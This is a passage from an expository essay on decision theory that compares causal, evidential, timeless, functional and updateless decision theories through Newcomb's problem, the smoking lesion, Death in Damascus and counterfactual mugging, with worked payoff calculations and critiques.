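Neal agrees with Aaronson that only a simulation could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99 percent. The fine detail of the chooser's brain might reveal whether a stray memory will sway her, but the predictor can't use that detail statistically because nobody in its records has a brain quite like hers.

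As before, this assumes that enough people are changeable. If nearly everyone had settled views, a chooser who knew her own views could guess the prediction, and she should take both boxes under EDT as well.

Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious, in which case a CDT chooser takes one box for the reason already given. If the simulation were not conscious, Neal would treat the predictor like any statistical predictor and take both boxes. So his advice can differ for two equally accurate predictors.

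Neal also doubts that a simulated chooser could coherently be indifferent to the real one. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people very like her, would have no reason to care about her own future. An egoist who cares about continuity with her future self can reject this argument.

A predictor with imperfect simulations might run several and go by the majority. Suppose it runs three, and that the real chooser and each simulated one take one box with probability *p*, each using separate random events. At least two of the simulations take one box with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, so the real chooser's expected payoff is

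$1,000,000 × [3*p*² − 2*p*³] + $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

The average payoff is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes roughly once in 6,000 games. The occasional extra $1,000 adds about 17 cents to the average, and the risk that two simulations take both boxes in the same game subtracts about 8 cents, leaving $1,000,000.08.

A chooser inside the game reaches the same answer. She has a 1 in 4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing loses $1,000. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

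−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

This is zero at the same value of *p*, as one would expect from Taylor's theorem. Neal takes the eight cents as proof that the real and simulated choosers are not one person who must always act alike. But always taking both boxes also passes the causal test, because one simulation can't outvote two others that take both. CDT needs another rule to select the plan worth $1 million over the plan worth $1,000.

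Neal finds a similar instability in a game of Ahmed's called Newcomb insurance. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, the other box is empty, and after choosing, the player must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is more than 75 percent accurate, CDT and EDT both recommend betting "right" once the player has chosen. Yet a player who takes one box and bets "right" would have got $50 more by taking both and betting "wrong", whatever the forecast was. Ahmed concludes that two-boxers can't use "you could have done better" as an argument for CDT. Neal replies that a CDT player who plans both steps together changes her mind each time she leans towards a plan, so she chooses more or less at random. A predictor that relies on statistics can't forecast such a player, so it can't produce the game.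 He argues that with a simulating predictor, a CDT player settles on taking one box and betting "right", as an EDT player does.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and voting

David Lewis argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems in which each player's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Neal thinks it is closer to the impersonal problem. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, face the same payoffs as in the dilemma described earlier. Sue's choice is some evidence of what Alice will do, but it is equally good evidence of what any similar embezzler would do.

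Under EDT, Alice should cooperate if doing so raises her probability that Sue cooperates by even 0.0005 and defecting lowers it by as much. On one natural model of her beliefs, her choice has at least this effect unless she already has as much evidence as she would get from watching about 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated. Neal agrees with CDT that she should defect. If embezzlers from one population pair up at random, the defectors end up $1,000 richer on average. His reason for likening the dilemma to the impersonal problem doesn't apply to exact copies, the case that troubled Carlsmith, because no forecast could be more specific to the chooser than a copy's choice. Neal leaves open whether an AI that a predictor can duplicate should choose as a human should.

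Voting fits the impersonal problem even more closely. Suppose that voters care only about themselves and that a referendum passes if more than half of those eligible vote yes. One vote almost never decides the result, but a supporter's own vote is some evidence that people like her are voting too. So voting can be the rational choice under EDT, while staying at home is the rational choice under CDT. Voters who care about others may have a good causal reason to vote, since a tiny chance of helping millions of people can be worth the trouble.

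Neal's other voting example is more awkward for EDT. A conscientious liberal knows that most conscientious people are conservative, and that her decision is evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about whether anyone else will. Under EDT, she should not vote, because her voting would be evidence that her opponents are voting. CDT probably gives the same answer, but only because voting takes time and is unlikely to change anything.

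### Whether the mechanism matters

A common view on LessWrong is that the predictor's method is irrelevant. On this view, if one-boxers find the million and two-boxers don't, and the chooser has no reason to think she is an exception, she should take one box, whether the predictor used a simulation or bowling scores. People who hold this view tend to see the simulation argument as a way of avoiding the problem.

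Taken literally, the view requires the premise that an act's value depends only on how likely each outcome is given the act. That premise is EDT, so accepting it means accepting EDT's other verdicts. Neal must assume the opposite, that a correlation due to a common cause gives no reason to act, even when the cause works through the chooser's own reasoning. He must also infer that what holds for every known causal story holds for an unknown one, a step Ahmed rejects.

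An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses what her decision function will output everywhere that function runs. A lesion doesn't run anyone's decision function, so on Neal's reading an FDT agent would smoke in both lesion cases. He is less sure what she would do when the forecast is statistical.

| Case | EDT | FDT, in Neal's reading | Neal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion affects desire | Smoke, if she notices the desire | Smoke | Smoke |
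| Lesion affects decision rule | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Impersonal Newcomb problem | One box | Uncertain | Both boxes |
| Standard problem, statistical predictor | One box | Uncertain | Both boxes |

A list of church members doesn't run the chooser's decision function either. If FDT therefore treats the prediction as independent of her decision, it takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, and its supporters can't claim that it does better than CDT here. But the predictor's statistics come from earlier choosers, who also had decision functions. If their functions count as the same as hers, FDT takes one box, though she then has to imagine that strangers chose differently in the past because of what she decides now. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". Against a simulating predictor, CDT also takes one box. FDT would have an advantage only if the predictor's model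 of her were accurate without being conscious, and Neal thinks nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether such a model is possible.

A one-boxer who follows EDT disagrees with Neal once the lesion affects the decision rule. She has to accept giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news, or else find a tickle that Neal has overlooked. A one-boxer who smokes in both lesion cases can agree with Neal until the impersonal problem. There the forecast is based on people who thought about the same question, and if they reasoned as she does, she can expect their answer to match hers. The lesion cases give her no such argument, because a lesion does not reason. This reply is only as strong as the resemblance between their reasoning and hers, and a crowd of Torontonians may take one box for many reasons unrelated to hers.

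She might also accept taking both boxes in the impersonal problem and object to it only in the standard one, because the standard forecast is about her in particular. That objection holds if the predictor has questioned her closely about how she makes decisions, but not if it has only her bowling scores, which would be the same whichever theory she followed. In Sjölander's terms, teaching her to take one box would not change the forecast, so it would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. Someone who favours one-boxing because it wins therefore has to ask how the predictor works.

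## Choosing the output of an algorithm: timeless and functional decision theory

The simulation argument gives a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box only if she might be the simulation and would want the real chooser to have the money. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), a chooser takes one box even if she knows that she is real and wants the money for herself. She treats herself as setting the output of the computation that produces her choice, and an accurate forecast also depends on that output.

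### A node for the output of a computation

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) uses two calculators to show that ordinary causal graphs leave something out. One is in Mongolia, the other is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose someone has inspected every part of both machines but hasn't done the multiplication herself. A reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks the two equally likely. If the screens were independent, a ticket paying $100 when Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would be worth $25 to her. But she wouldn't pay ten cents for it, because she expects the screens to agree.

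Correlations between distant things usually have a common cause, such as the factory that made both calculators. But once an observer knows the full state of each calculator, learning about the factory wouldn't help her predict the screens. She still expects them to show the same answer, though she doesn't yet know what it is. Yudkowsky adds a node for the product of the two numbers and draws an arrow from it to each screen. The node represents a fact of arithmetic that she doesn't yet know because her computing power is limited. He doesn't claim that numbers exert forces on calculators.

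He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. The chooser is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer that others can copy exactly. Experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., put the copy through the game, and fill the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. Two chains of arrows run from the output of his computation to the payout:

- output of the computation → Andy's choice → payout
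- output of the computation → copy's choice → contents of the opaque box → payout

No arrow runs from Andy's choice to the contents, so the graph doesn't require the future to affect the past. To decide, a TDT agent intervenes on the output node and follows the arrows, much as a CDT agent intervenes on the act. If the predictor is right only 99 percent of the time, the arrow to the forecast carries a probability of 0.99, and the expected payoffs are:

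- output set to one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- output set to two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent therefore takes one box. The calculation doesn't use its credence that it is the copy. If Andy found out that he was the original, the figures would stay the same as long as the forecast still depended on the same output.

Yudkowsky thinks that a causal decision theorist treats his own choice as an exception. In his example, Bob has watched the predictor get a thousand games right. When another player takes only the opaque box, Bob expects it to hold a million dollars. On his own turn, he deletes the arrows leading into his choice from his causal graph and treats the box's contents as independent of what he chooses, although the same graph would have failed for every player he watched. If the predictor has copied Bob, Bob is also imagining that one computation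 can have two different answers, as if 678 × 987 could be one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

The predictor doesn't have to run a copy. Gauss is supposed to have summed the numbers from 1 to 100 as a schoolboy without adding them one by one, and a predictor might reach Andy's answer by a similar shortcut. It might also simulate him in rooms of every colour except green, find that 999 in 1,000 of the simulated Andys take one box, and forecast that the real Andy, whose room is green, will too. That would work as long as Andy didn't know that green marked the real room. Yudkowsky uses one node for both computations when a shortcut provably gives Andy's answer. If the shortcut is only reliable, he draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast, a solution he calls somewhat ad hoc.

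### The smoking lesion and the Prisoner's Dilemma

TDT and EDT give the same figures for Newcomb's problem, so it takes another problem, such as the smoking lesion, to show whether they differ. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), 99 percent of people with the lesion die of cancer, compared with 1 percent of people without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

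The lesion influences whether people smoke, but it does not depend on the output of anyone's computation. The graph therefore has an arrow from the output to the act but none from the output to the lesion. Setting the output to "smoke" changes the act but not the chance of cancer. In the table, half of all people have the lesion, and only they smoke. For CDT, the chance of a full box and the chance that the other player cooperates are also 50 percent each.

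| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: one box / both | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| Smoking lesion: abstain / smoke | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| Dilemma with an exact copy: cooperate / defect | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |

Yudkowsky prefers to tell the story with chewing gum, because smoking does cause cancer. In his version, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, which gum helps prevent. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 percent among people with the gene and from 11 to 8 percent among the rest. Someone with an even chance of having the gene lowers her risk from 55 to 48.5 percent by chewing, and TDT recommends that she chew. EDT recommends against it because most chewers have the gene, unless the tickle defence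 applies.

These stories take some work to make consistent. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. Yudkowsky therefore has to suppose that people with the gene run a different decision procedure from everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion changes what people want and that the agent can't tell what she wants. Smoking then benefits her only if she has the lesion, so its expected gain is $500, not $1,000. They conclude that the problem is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

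A causal decision theorist has her own reason to think that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ. She would pay to bind herself to one-boxing before the forecast, but not to bind herself to abstain from smoking, because that wouldn't make the lesion any less likely. Both papers use this contrast to argue that someone can consistently take one box and smoke. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper held in 1978 that the two problems have the same structure, so a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and abstain.

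In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the output node has an arrow to each player's act. Setting it to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, so TDT recommends cooperating. This doesn't require either player to care about the other or to be unsure which of the two he is. Carlsmith's red and blue hats, which removed that uncertainty, make no difference unless the players' reasoning depends on hat colour. But against a simple program that always cooperates, TDT agrees with CDT and recommends defecting. No arrow leads from the agent's computation to the program's act, so defecting yields $1,001,000 and cooperating yields $1,000,000.

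### The rule of functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the output node and states the rule more simply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both authors worked, gives an informal version. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) tells the agent to choose the output of its decision algorithm with the best effects across all instances of that algorithm. For the formal version, let P be the agent's probabilities, G its graph, *x* what it has observed and V its payoff, and let "do" mark an intervention. The three theories choose the act *a* that maximises:

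- EDT: E(V | act = *a*, observation = *x*)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

FDT(P, G, *x*) is the output of the agent's own decision function, given its beliefs and what it has seen. The agent's model therefore contains a variable for the result of the calculation it is performing. This is harmless, because the agent can name a quantity without knowing its value. But the agent must then consider outputs that the function can't in fact have, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to reason about such impossibilities.

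An agent that follows FDT may be nearly certain that it will take one box and that the box is full, but this gives it no reason to take both. To evaluate two-boxing, it supposes that its function outputs "take both". On that supposition, the predictor has probably foreseen the choice and left the box empty, so the agent calculates that two-boxing is worth only $11,000, even though it believes the box is full.

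The best choice therefore depends on which parts of the world change along with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Neither has to cause the other, and they don't need a common cause. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both give 7,336 for 6288 + 1048, even if humans built one and aliens the other. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would write something else if the answer were different. Coincidental similarity doesn't create subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris calculator with a green one would leave the other pink.

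One of their examples separates dependence from correlation better than the lesion case does. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has no termites and will pay on receiving it, or she has termites and won't pay. Under EDT, she pays once the letter arrives, because paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't prevent this, since she may already understand her own motives perfectly.

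Under FDT, she should refuse, because her output affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1 percent, an agent who would refuse loses $10,000 on average. An agent who would pay loses the same $10,000, plus $1,000 in the 99 percent of cases in which her house is sound, for an average loss of $10,990. She should also refuse under CDT, because the payment can't remove termites.

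FDT differs from TDT in two main ways. First, it omits the extra steps that the 2010 TDT procedure was to include. These were related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, the requirement that a choice still look best to someone who expects to make it. Second, FDT handles observations differently. A CDT agent uses an observation to revise its probabilities, whereas an FDT agent uses it to identify which output to set, namely the one its function gives for that observation. This is why FDT recommends one-boxing even when the agent can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as Wei Dai's theory does.

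### Death in Damascus

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends FDT with a case that Gibbard and Harper had made well known among philosophers. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death works from an appointment book that lists where each person will be, based on a perfect forecast.

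In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. Under FDT, when the man supposes that his algorithm has a different output, he also supposes that the entry in the book changes to match, so he dies either way. Staying is then worth $0 and fleeing −$1,000, so he stays home.

Under CDT, the book is already written. Let *q* be the probability that it says Damascus.

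- staying: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000
- fleeing: *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Staying is better when *q* is below 0.5005, and fleeing is better when it is above. But a man who expects to stay must also expect Death in Damascus, which gives him a reason to flee. Once he expects to flee, he has a reason to stay. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes this as decision instability. The man could keep reversing himself all night, or stop after a few rounds and act on whatever he then believes. In Joyce's solution, he settles at the point of indifference, where his probability of staying is 50.05 percent.

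Once he is indifferent, he stops changing his mind, but he still calculates as if Death's location were independent of his own. Suppose someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets it decide where he goes, he has an even chance of surviving, because even Death can't predict it.

| | Expected payoff under CDT, at *q* = 0.5005 | Expected payoff under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $499,500 | $0 |
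| Flee | $499,500 | −$1,000 |
| Buy the coin and follow it | $499,499 | $499,499 |

Under CDT, he refuses the coin, although he is certain that he will die without it. This seems to me a much stronger point against CDT than his indecision. Causal theorists can say that some situations are hopeless, and that whichever city he chooses, he would have lived had he chosen the other. They have a harder time explaining why he should refuse to pay a dollar for a 50 percent chance of survival.

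EDT also recommends staying and, when the coin is available, buying it, so this case favours FDT only over CDT. The termite letter favours FDT over EDT. Together, the two cases show that FDT is meant to take into account the correlations that run through the agent's decision function and ignore the others, which requires a way to tell them apart.

### When two processes compute the same function

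Yudkowsky and Soares give no general method for inferring graphs of subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. In simple cases the graph is obvious from the story. Real predictors may fall somewhere between a simulation and a lesion, as Neal's bowling scores suggest.

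William MacAskill made this a central objection in his 2019 critique. Suppose that some physical process in the chooser, much like the lesion, makes her more likely to take one box and also puts the money in that box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an agent examines the process, works out that it will make her a one-boxer, and fills the box. The agent looks like a predictor, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill sees no reason why adding an agent between the process and the money should matter so much. In a series of cases where the agent understands less and less of what it is doing, a tiny physical change would at some point flip FDT's advice.

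Part of this objection has an answer. An agent who is unsure whether the forecast depends on her function can include that uncertainty in the graph, as Yudkowsky allows. Let *c* be her probability that it does depend on it, in which case it is 99 percent accurate, and suppose that otherwise her output has no bearing on the contents. One-boxing then has an expected advantage of

*c* × $980,000 − $1,000

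The advantage is $489,000 at *c* = 0.5 and $97,000 at *c* = 0.1, and it reaches zero when *c* is about 0.001. The advice still flips there, but this discontinuity is not a problem, because the two acts are by then almost equally good and EDT's advice flips in the same way at an accuracy of 0.5005.

The answer assumes that there is a fact for her to be unsure about, which MacAskill also doubts. He imagines a calculator from a foreign country that is exactly like ours except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If the convention there is reversed, it runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. The machine's physics doesn't settle which description is right. He therefore argues that even when a predictor simulates the chooser,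 whether it runs her algorithm depends on how someone chooses to interpret its states.

The minus sign seems harmless. Under either reading, the foreign display depends on the same sum as ours, and if the sum had a different value, both displays would change. FDT needs a relation between outputs, which can hold despite a change of notation. MacAskill's deeper worry is that a loose enough scheme of interpretation could match almost any complicated process to almost any algorithm. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the chooser's algorithm, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with her decision.

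Yudkowsky's example of Mongolia and Neptune suggests excluding such matches by asking whether someone who knew the physical state of both systems, but had not worked out what they would do, would learn anything about one output from the other. She would learn something from the foreign calculator, whatever its minus sign means, but not from an economy that fits only under an interpretation invented afterwards. This test is far from complete. It depends on what a particular agent can't yet work out, so an agent with more computing power might draw a different graph of the same situation. It also leaves open how much two people's reasoning must have in common before one person's choice informs the other's in the right way.

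Soares has replied to a related worry of Carlsmith's by separating a person from her decision algorithm, which is much smaller. He imagines that Omega has a little sister, Omicron, who can't foresee what you will draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you will take one box. Your memories and moods affect the drawing, but they don't affect your choice of boxes if you reduce Newcomb's problem to a simple comparison of payoffs, so Omicron needs to model only that comparison. Soares would say that the algorithm, rather than he himself, controls what Omicron puts in the box, and that he also follows the algorithm.

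This is a good answer to anyone who thinks, as Aaronson did, that the predictor must contain a whole copy of the chooser. It also explains how two strangers can reason alike in a simple game but behave differently elsewhere. It helps least with people who find the problem hard. Soares concedes that when someone is still wavering between decision theories, much more of her affects the choice, including her personality and whichever arguments she heard last. The part of her that makes the choice may then be most of her, and a predictor with a simple model may not be running that part.

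He also argues that imperfect predictors raise no new issue. He says any decision problem splits into the case where the predictor reasoned accurately and the case where it didn't. The rival theories agree about how to combine the cases and about what to do when the predictor is wrong, so they must disagree about a perfect predictor. A causal decision theorist needn't accept the split. If the box is already full, taking one box makes the forecast accurate and taking both makes it inaccurate, so for her the probability of each case depends on the act. The split also sorts cases by whether the forecast matched the choice, and a lesion could match the choice just as well, so MacAskill's question about why the forecast matched is still unanswered.

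FDT can also run into trouble when someone else has computed the same function. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", his father would probably have had none and the man wouldn't exist. So FDT tells him to have children and be miserable, whereas a causal decision theorist with the same father would stay childless and be happier.

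Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything about FDT in general. The agent could instead suppose only that he himself is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice in this problem, which would leave his father's decision unchanged. But the broader supposition also lets an FDT agent cooperate with a stranger who reasons as she does. A defender could reply that the father's situation was different from the agent's, or that the problem is unfair because the payoff depends on someone else's decision. Either reply needs an account of when two decisions count as the same decision.

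### How a mistaken graph shows itself

In Newcomb's problem, a reader can infer what the graph assumes from the expected payoffs. Let *d* be the amount by which setting the output to one-boxing raises the probability of a full box. The expected payoff of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, the graph has no path from the output to the contents. If one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead, *d* is 0.98, and the graph attributes the whole correlation between a 99 percent accurate forecast and the choice to the forecast's dependence on the chooser's function. Anyone who reports a figure like that should be able to explain how the predictor has access to the function.

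An agent whose graph leaves out a real dependence will expect money that it doesn't get. Yudkowsky gives the example of a causal agent who hasn't yet decided what to do and, knowing that 63 of the last 100 boxes were full, puts the chance of a full box at 63 percent. The predictor offers it a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full, returning $500 if it is. The bet appears to be worth an extra $215. But a reliable predictor has foreseen this choice and left the opaque box empty, so the agent leaves with $900. The agent can avoid this mistake if it correctly predicts its own decision before making it, though it will still expect to get nothing by taking only the opaque box.

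The opposite error is to include a dependence in the graph that doesn't exist. A chooser who faces the bowling-score predictor and copies her graph from the case of Andy expects $990,000 from one-boxing. If her reasoning has no connection with her score, she gives up $1,000 for nothing. An agent who draws an arrow from her output to the lesion makes the same mistake, and gives up smoking without reducing her risk of cancer.

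The output node can be too broad, as in Schwarz's case of the unhappy father, but it can also be too narrow. If two copies sit in rooms of different colours and each represents the other's decision with a separate node, each will calculate that defecting is worth an extra $1,000, and both will leave with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky proposes trying the other act once, out of curiosity, to see whether the result matches the graph's prediction. A causal agent that expects an empty box if it takes only one would be surprised to find a million. An evidential agent that avoids gum could try chewing it for a few months and would find that it had fewer abscesses, not more. He argues that TDT's predictions would pass such tests.

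The causal decision theorist objects that a good predictor also foresees the experiment, so the trial changes the prediction as well as the choice. She thinks that in a proper test, an outside force the predictor didn't anticipate would press the one-box button, and the box would then be empty. Yudkowsky accepts that no experiment can settle what would have followed from a decision nobody made. Trials can still show that a graph misrepresents the predictor's method, but Omega never plays twice with the same person, so a chooser must rely on what she knows about that method.

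## Choosing a policy in advance: updateless and anthropic decision theory

A chooser who treats herself as setting the output of a computation still has to decide how to use what she observes. This hardly matters in the original Newcomb problem, because she sees nothing that shows what the opaque box contains. In problems where she does see such evidence, she can either update her probabilities on it and then set the output that looks best, or choose a policy beforehand and follow it whatever she sees. The two methods lead to different choices when a predictor responds to what she would do in situations that may never arise.

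### The transparent problem as a choice among four policies

Suppose the chooser sees a million dollars in the large box. If she enters this fact in her graph before deciding, the box is full whichever output she sets, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. A good predictor expects this and therefore rarely fills the box for her.

To compare policies instead, she considers what she would do if she saw the large box full and what she would do if she saw it empty, which gives four possible policies. Suppose that the predictor fills the large box if it expects her to take only that box on seeing it full, and that this forecast is right 99 percent of the time.

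| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

Her best policy is to leave the $1,000 if she sees that the box is full and take it if she sees that the box is empty. Refusing the $1,000 when the box is empty gains her nothing, because this predictor never considers what she would do in that case.

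Critch recommends refusing it anyway, because his predictor also imagines her in front of an empty box. If she would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box, that predictor may fill the box, with probability *f*, or leave it empty. Her average payoff is then $1,000 + *f* × $999,000. If she would take one box in either case, she is certain to get $1,000,000. Being willing to refuse is worth $499,500 when *f* is 0.5 and nothing when *f* is 1.

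The willingness costs her nothing against a perfect predictor of this kind, because she never meets a real empty box. It can cost her money against Critch's weaker predictor, which is perfect 10 percent of the time and fills the box at random otherwise. If "at random" means a fair coin, someone who always takes one box finds it empty in 45 percent of games and leaves with nothing. She still averages $550,000, compared with $500,500 for the mixed policy when *f* is 0.5. The mixed policy is better only when *f* is above about 0.995. So leaving money beside an empty box is good advice for some predictors and bad advice for others, but leaving it beside a full box is good advice for both.

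### Paying after a lost coin toss

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a chooser who is asked to pay and gets nothing in return, unlike someone who takes one box in front of a visible million. Omega tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She knows that Omega is honest and that they will never meet again. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so she can't assume that another version of her is collecting the prize in a parallel branch of the universe.

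Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth $0. After the toss, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. Had she known about the game beforehand, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she ever refused Omega, and a causal decision theorist would have advised her to sign. But she first hears of the game when the coin has already landed. Nesov asked whether giving up the $100 is then an example of winning.

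According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. The chooser already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying cannot cause a gain and isn't evidence of one. According to the same article, it is unclear what timeless decision theory recommends.

One reader tried to use a lottery to make paying Omega seem natural. A company has two $100 lottery tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. It calls at your house while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you. He picks the losing ticket and asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay Bob, and some commenters thought the two cases were exactly alike. But you will go on living next door to Bob and may want more favours like this from him, and neither reason applies to Omega.

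A symmetric version of the game gives a better argument for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. People who would always pay gain $9,900 every time, and people who would always refuse gain nothing, so paying no longer loses money on either side of the coin. The argument doesn't fully carry over to Nesov's version, though. In the symmetric game, someone who expects to make the same choice on heads and tails can treat her payment as evidence that Omega will reward her, but in Nesov's version the person asked to pay can no longer receive a reward.

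The best-known objection introduces a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the probability of meeting No-mega is *p* and the probability of meeting Omega is 1 − *p*, the policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so refusing is better when *p* is above about 0.33. A commenter replied that once Omega is standing in front of you, you can be certain that it exists and almost certain that No-mega doesn't. Another pointed out that this reply relies on updating, which the payer claims not to do. If she may use the fact that Omega has appeared, it is unclear why she may not also use the fact that the coin landed tails.

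The more careful answer is that a policy can prescribe an act for the specific situation of meeting Omega. The right act then depends on how likely it was beforehand that Omega would come alone, compared with how likely it was that No-mega would be secretly watching too. This comparison still requires prior probabilities. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, asks where the figure of 0.5 comes from, given that someone hearing about the toss for the first time may never have been in a position to bet on it. The $4,950 is the expected value for someone who knows the rules but not the result, a position Nesov's chooser has never been in.

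### Updateless decision theory

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a theory under which an agent pays Omega without needing a special rule. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code and receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output Y, which it chooses in four steps.

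1. The agent represents the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If it doesn't know which program describes the world, it considers a list of candidates and gives each a fixed weight.
2. For each possible Y, it supposes that S returns Y on input X. Everything in those programs that runs S on X then gets Y. So does anything that runs a different program which provably has the same output.
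3. It works out how each program would run as a result. Since it can't prove every mathematical fact it needs, Wei Dai gave it a "mathematical intuition" module that assigns probabilities to the possible runs.
4. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility across the whole list.

The agent never deletes the programs that its input seems to rule out. Many of them don't affect the comparison anyway, because they run the same way whatever S returns on X. But a program in which the coin landed heads and Omega is predicting how S would respond to tails does depend on that output, so it still counts.

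In Wei Dai's version of the counterfactual mugging, the AI starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with $0 on the losing side of the coin and $10,100 on the winning side, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 on either side. Paying therefore gains it $4,950 on average, which matches Nesov's figure. Paying can be worthwhile even if Omega predicts imperfectly. If deciding to pay raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by *d*, the expected gain is 0.5 × *d* × $10,000 and the expected cost is $50, so the AI should pay whenever *d* is above 0.01.

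Wei Dai used an urn of five red and five white balls to show how an agent that never updates can still learn. Before each draw, the agent sees the list of balls drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The rule with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so the agent says 1/2 before the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball. Ordinary updating would give the same numbers, but the agent arrives at them by choosing a good response to each list of draws.

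MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) raised a similar worry, using sandwiches as an example. Someone expected to prefer avocado, but has since tried both fillings and prefers hummus. If she judges options by her old probabilities, she seems bound to order avocado. Abram Demski replied that even by the old probabilities, the policy "hummus if I turn out to like hummus" beats "avocado whatever I find". Choosing a policy by the old probabilities and choosing an act by the updated ones give different results only in cases like Nesov's, where an act in one situation affects the payoff in another.

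UDT and timeless decision theory (TDT) share a starting point, but they use different probabilities to compare the agent's possible outputs. After seeing the coin land tails, a TDT agent evaluates its outputs in a world where the coin landed tails, while a UDT agent still uses the probabilities it had before seeing anything.

The 2009 version had a flaw, which Wei Dai corrected in 2010. It optimised the output for the input it had actually received, one input at a time. Suppose an experimenter copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and pays both only if they name different letters. Copy 1 can't tell whether A or B is better until it knows what the same algorithm returns for the input "2", and copy 2 has the same difficulty. Both might name A. The corrected agent instead picks an entire table, such as "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and each copy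 looks up its own line. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a calculation that the agent can do before receiving any input. For every possible table *f*, it computes
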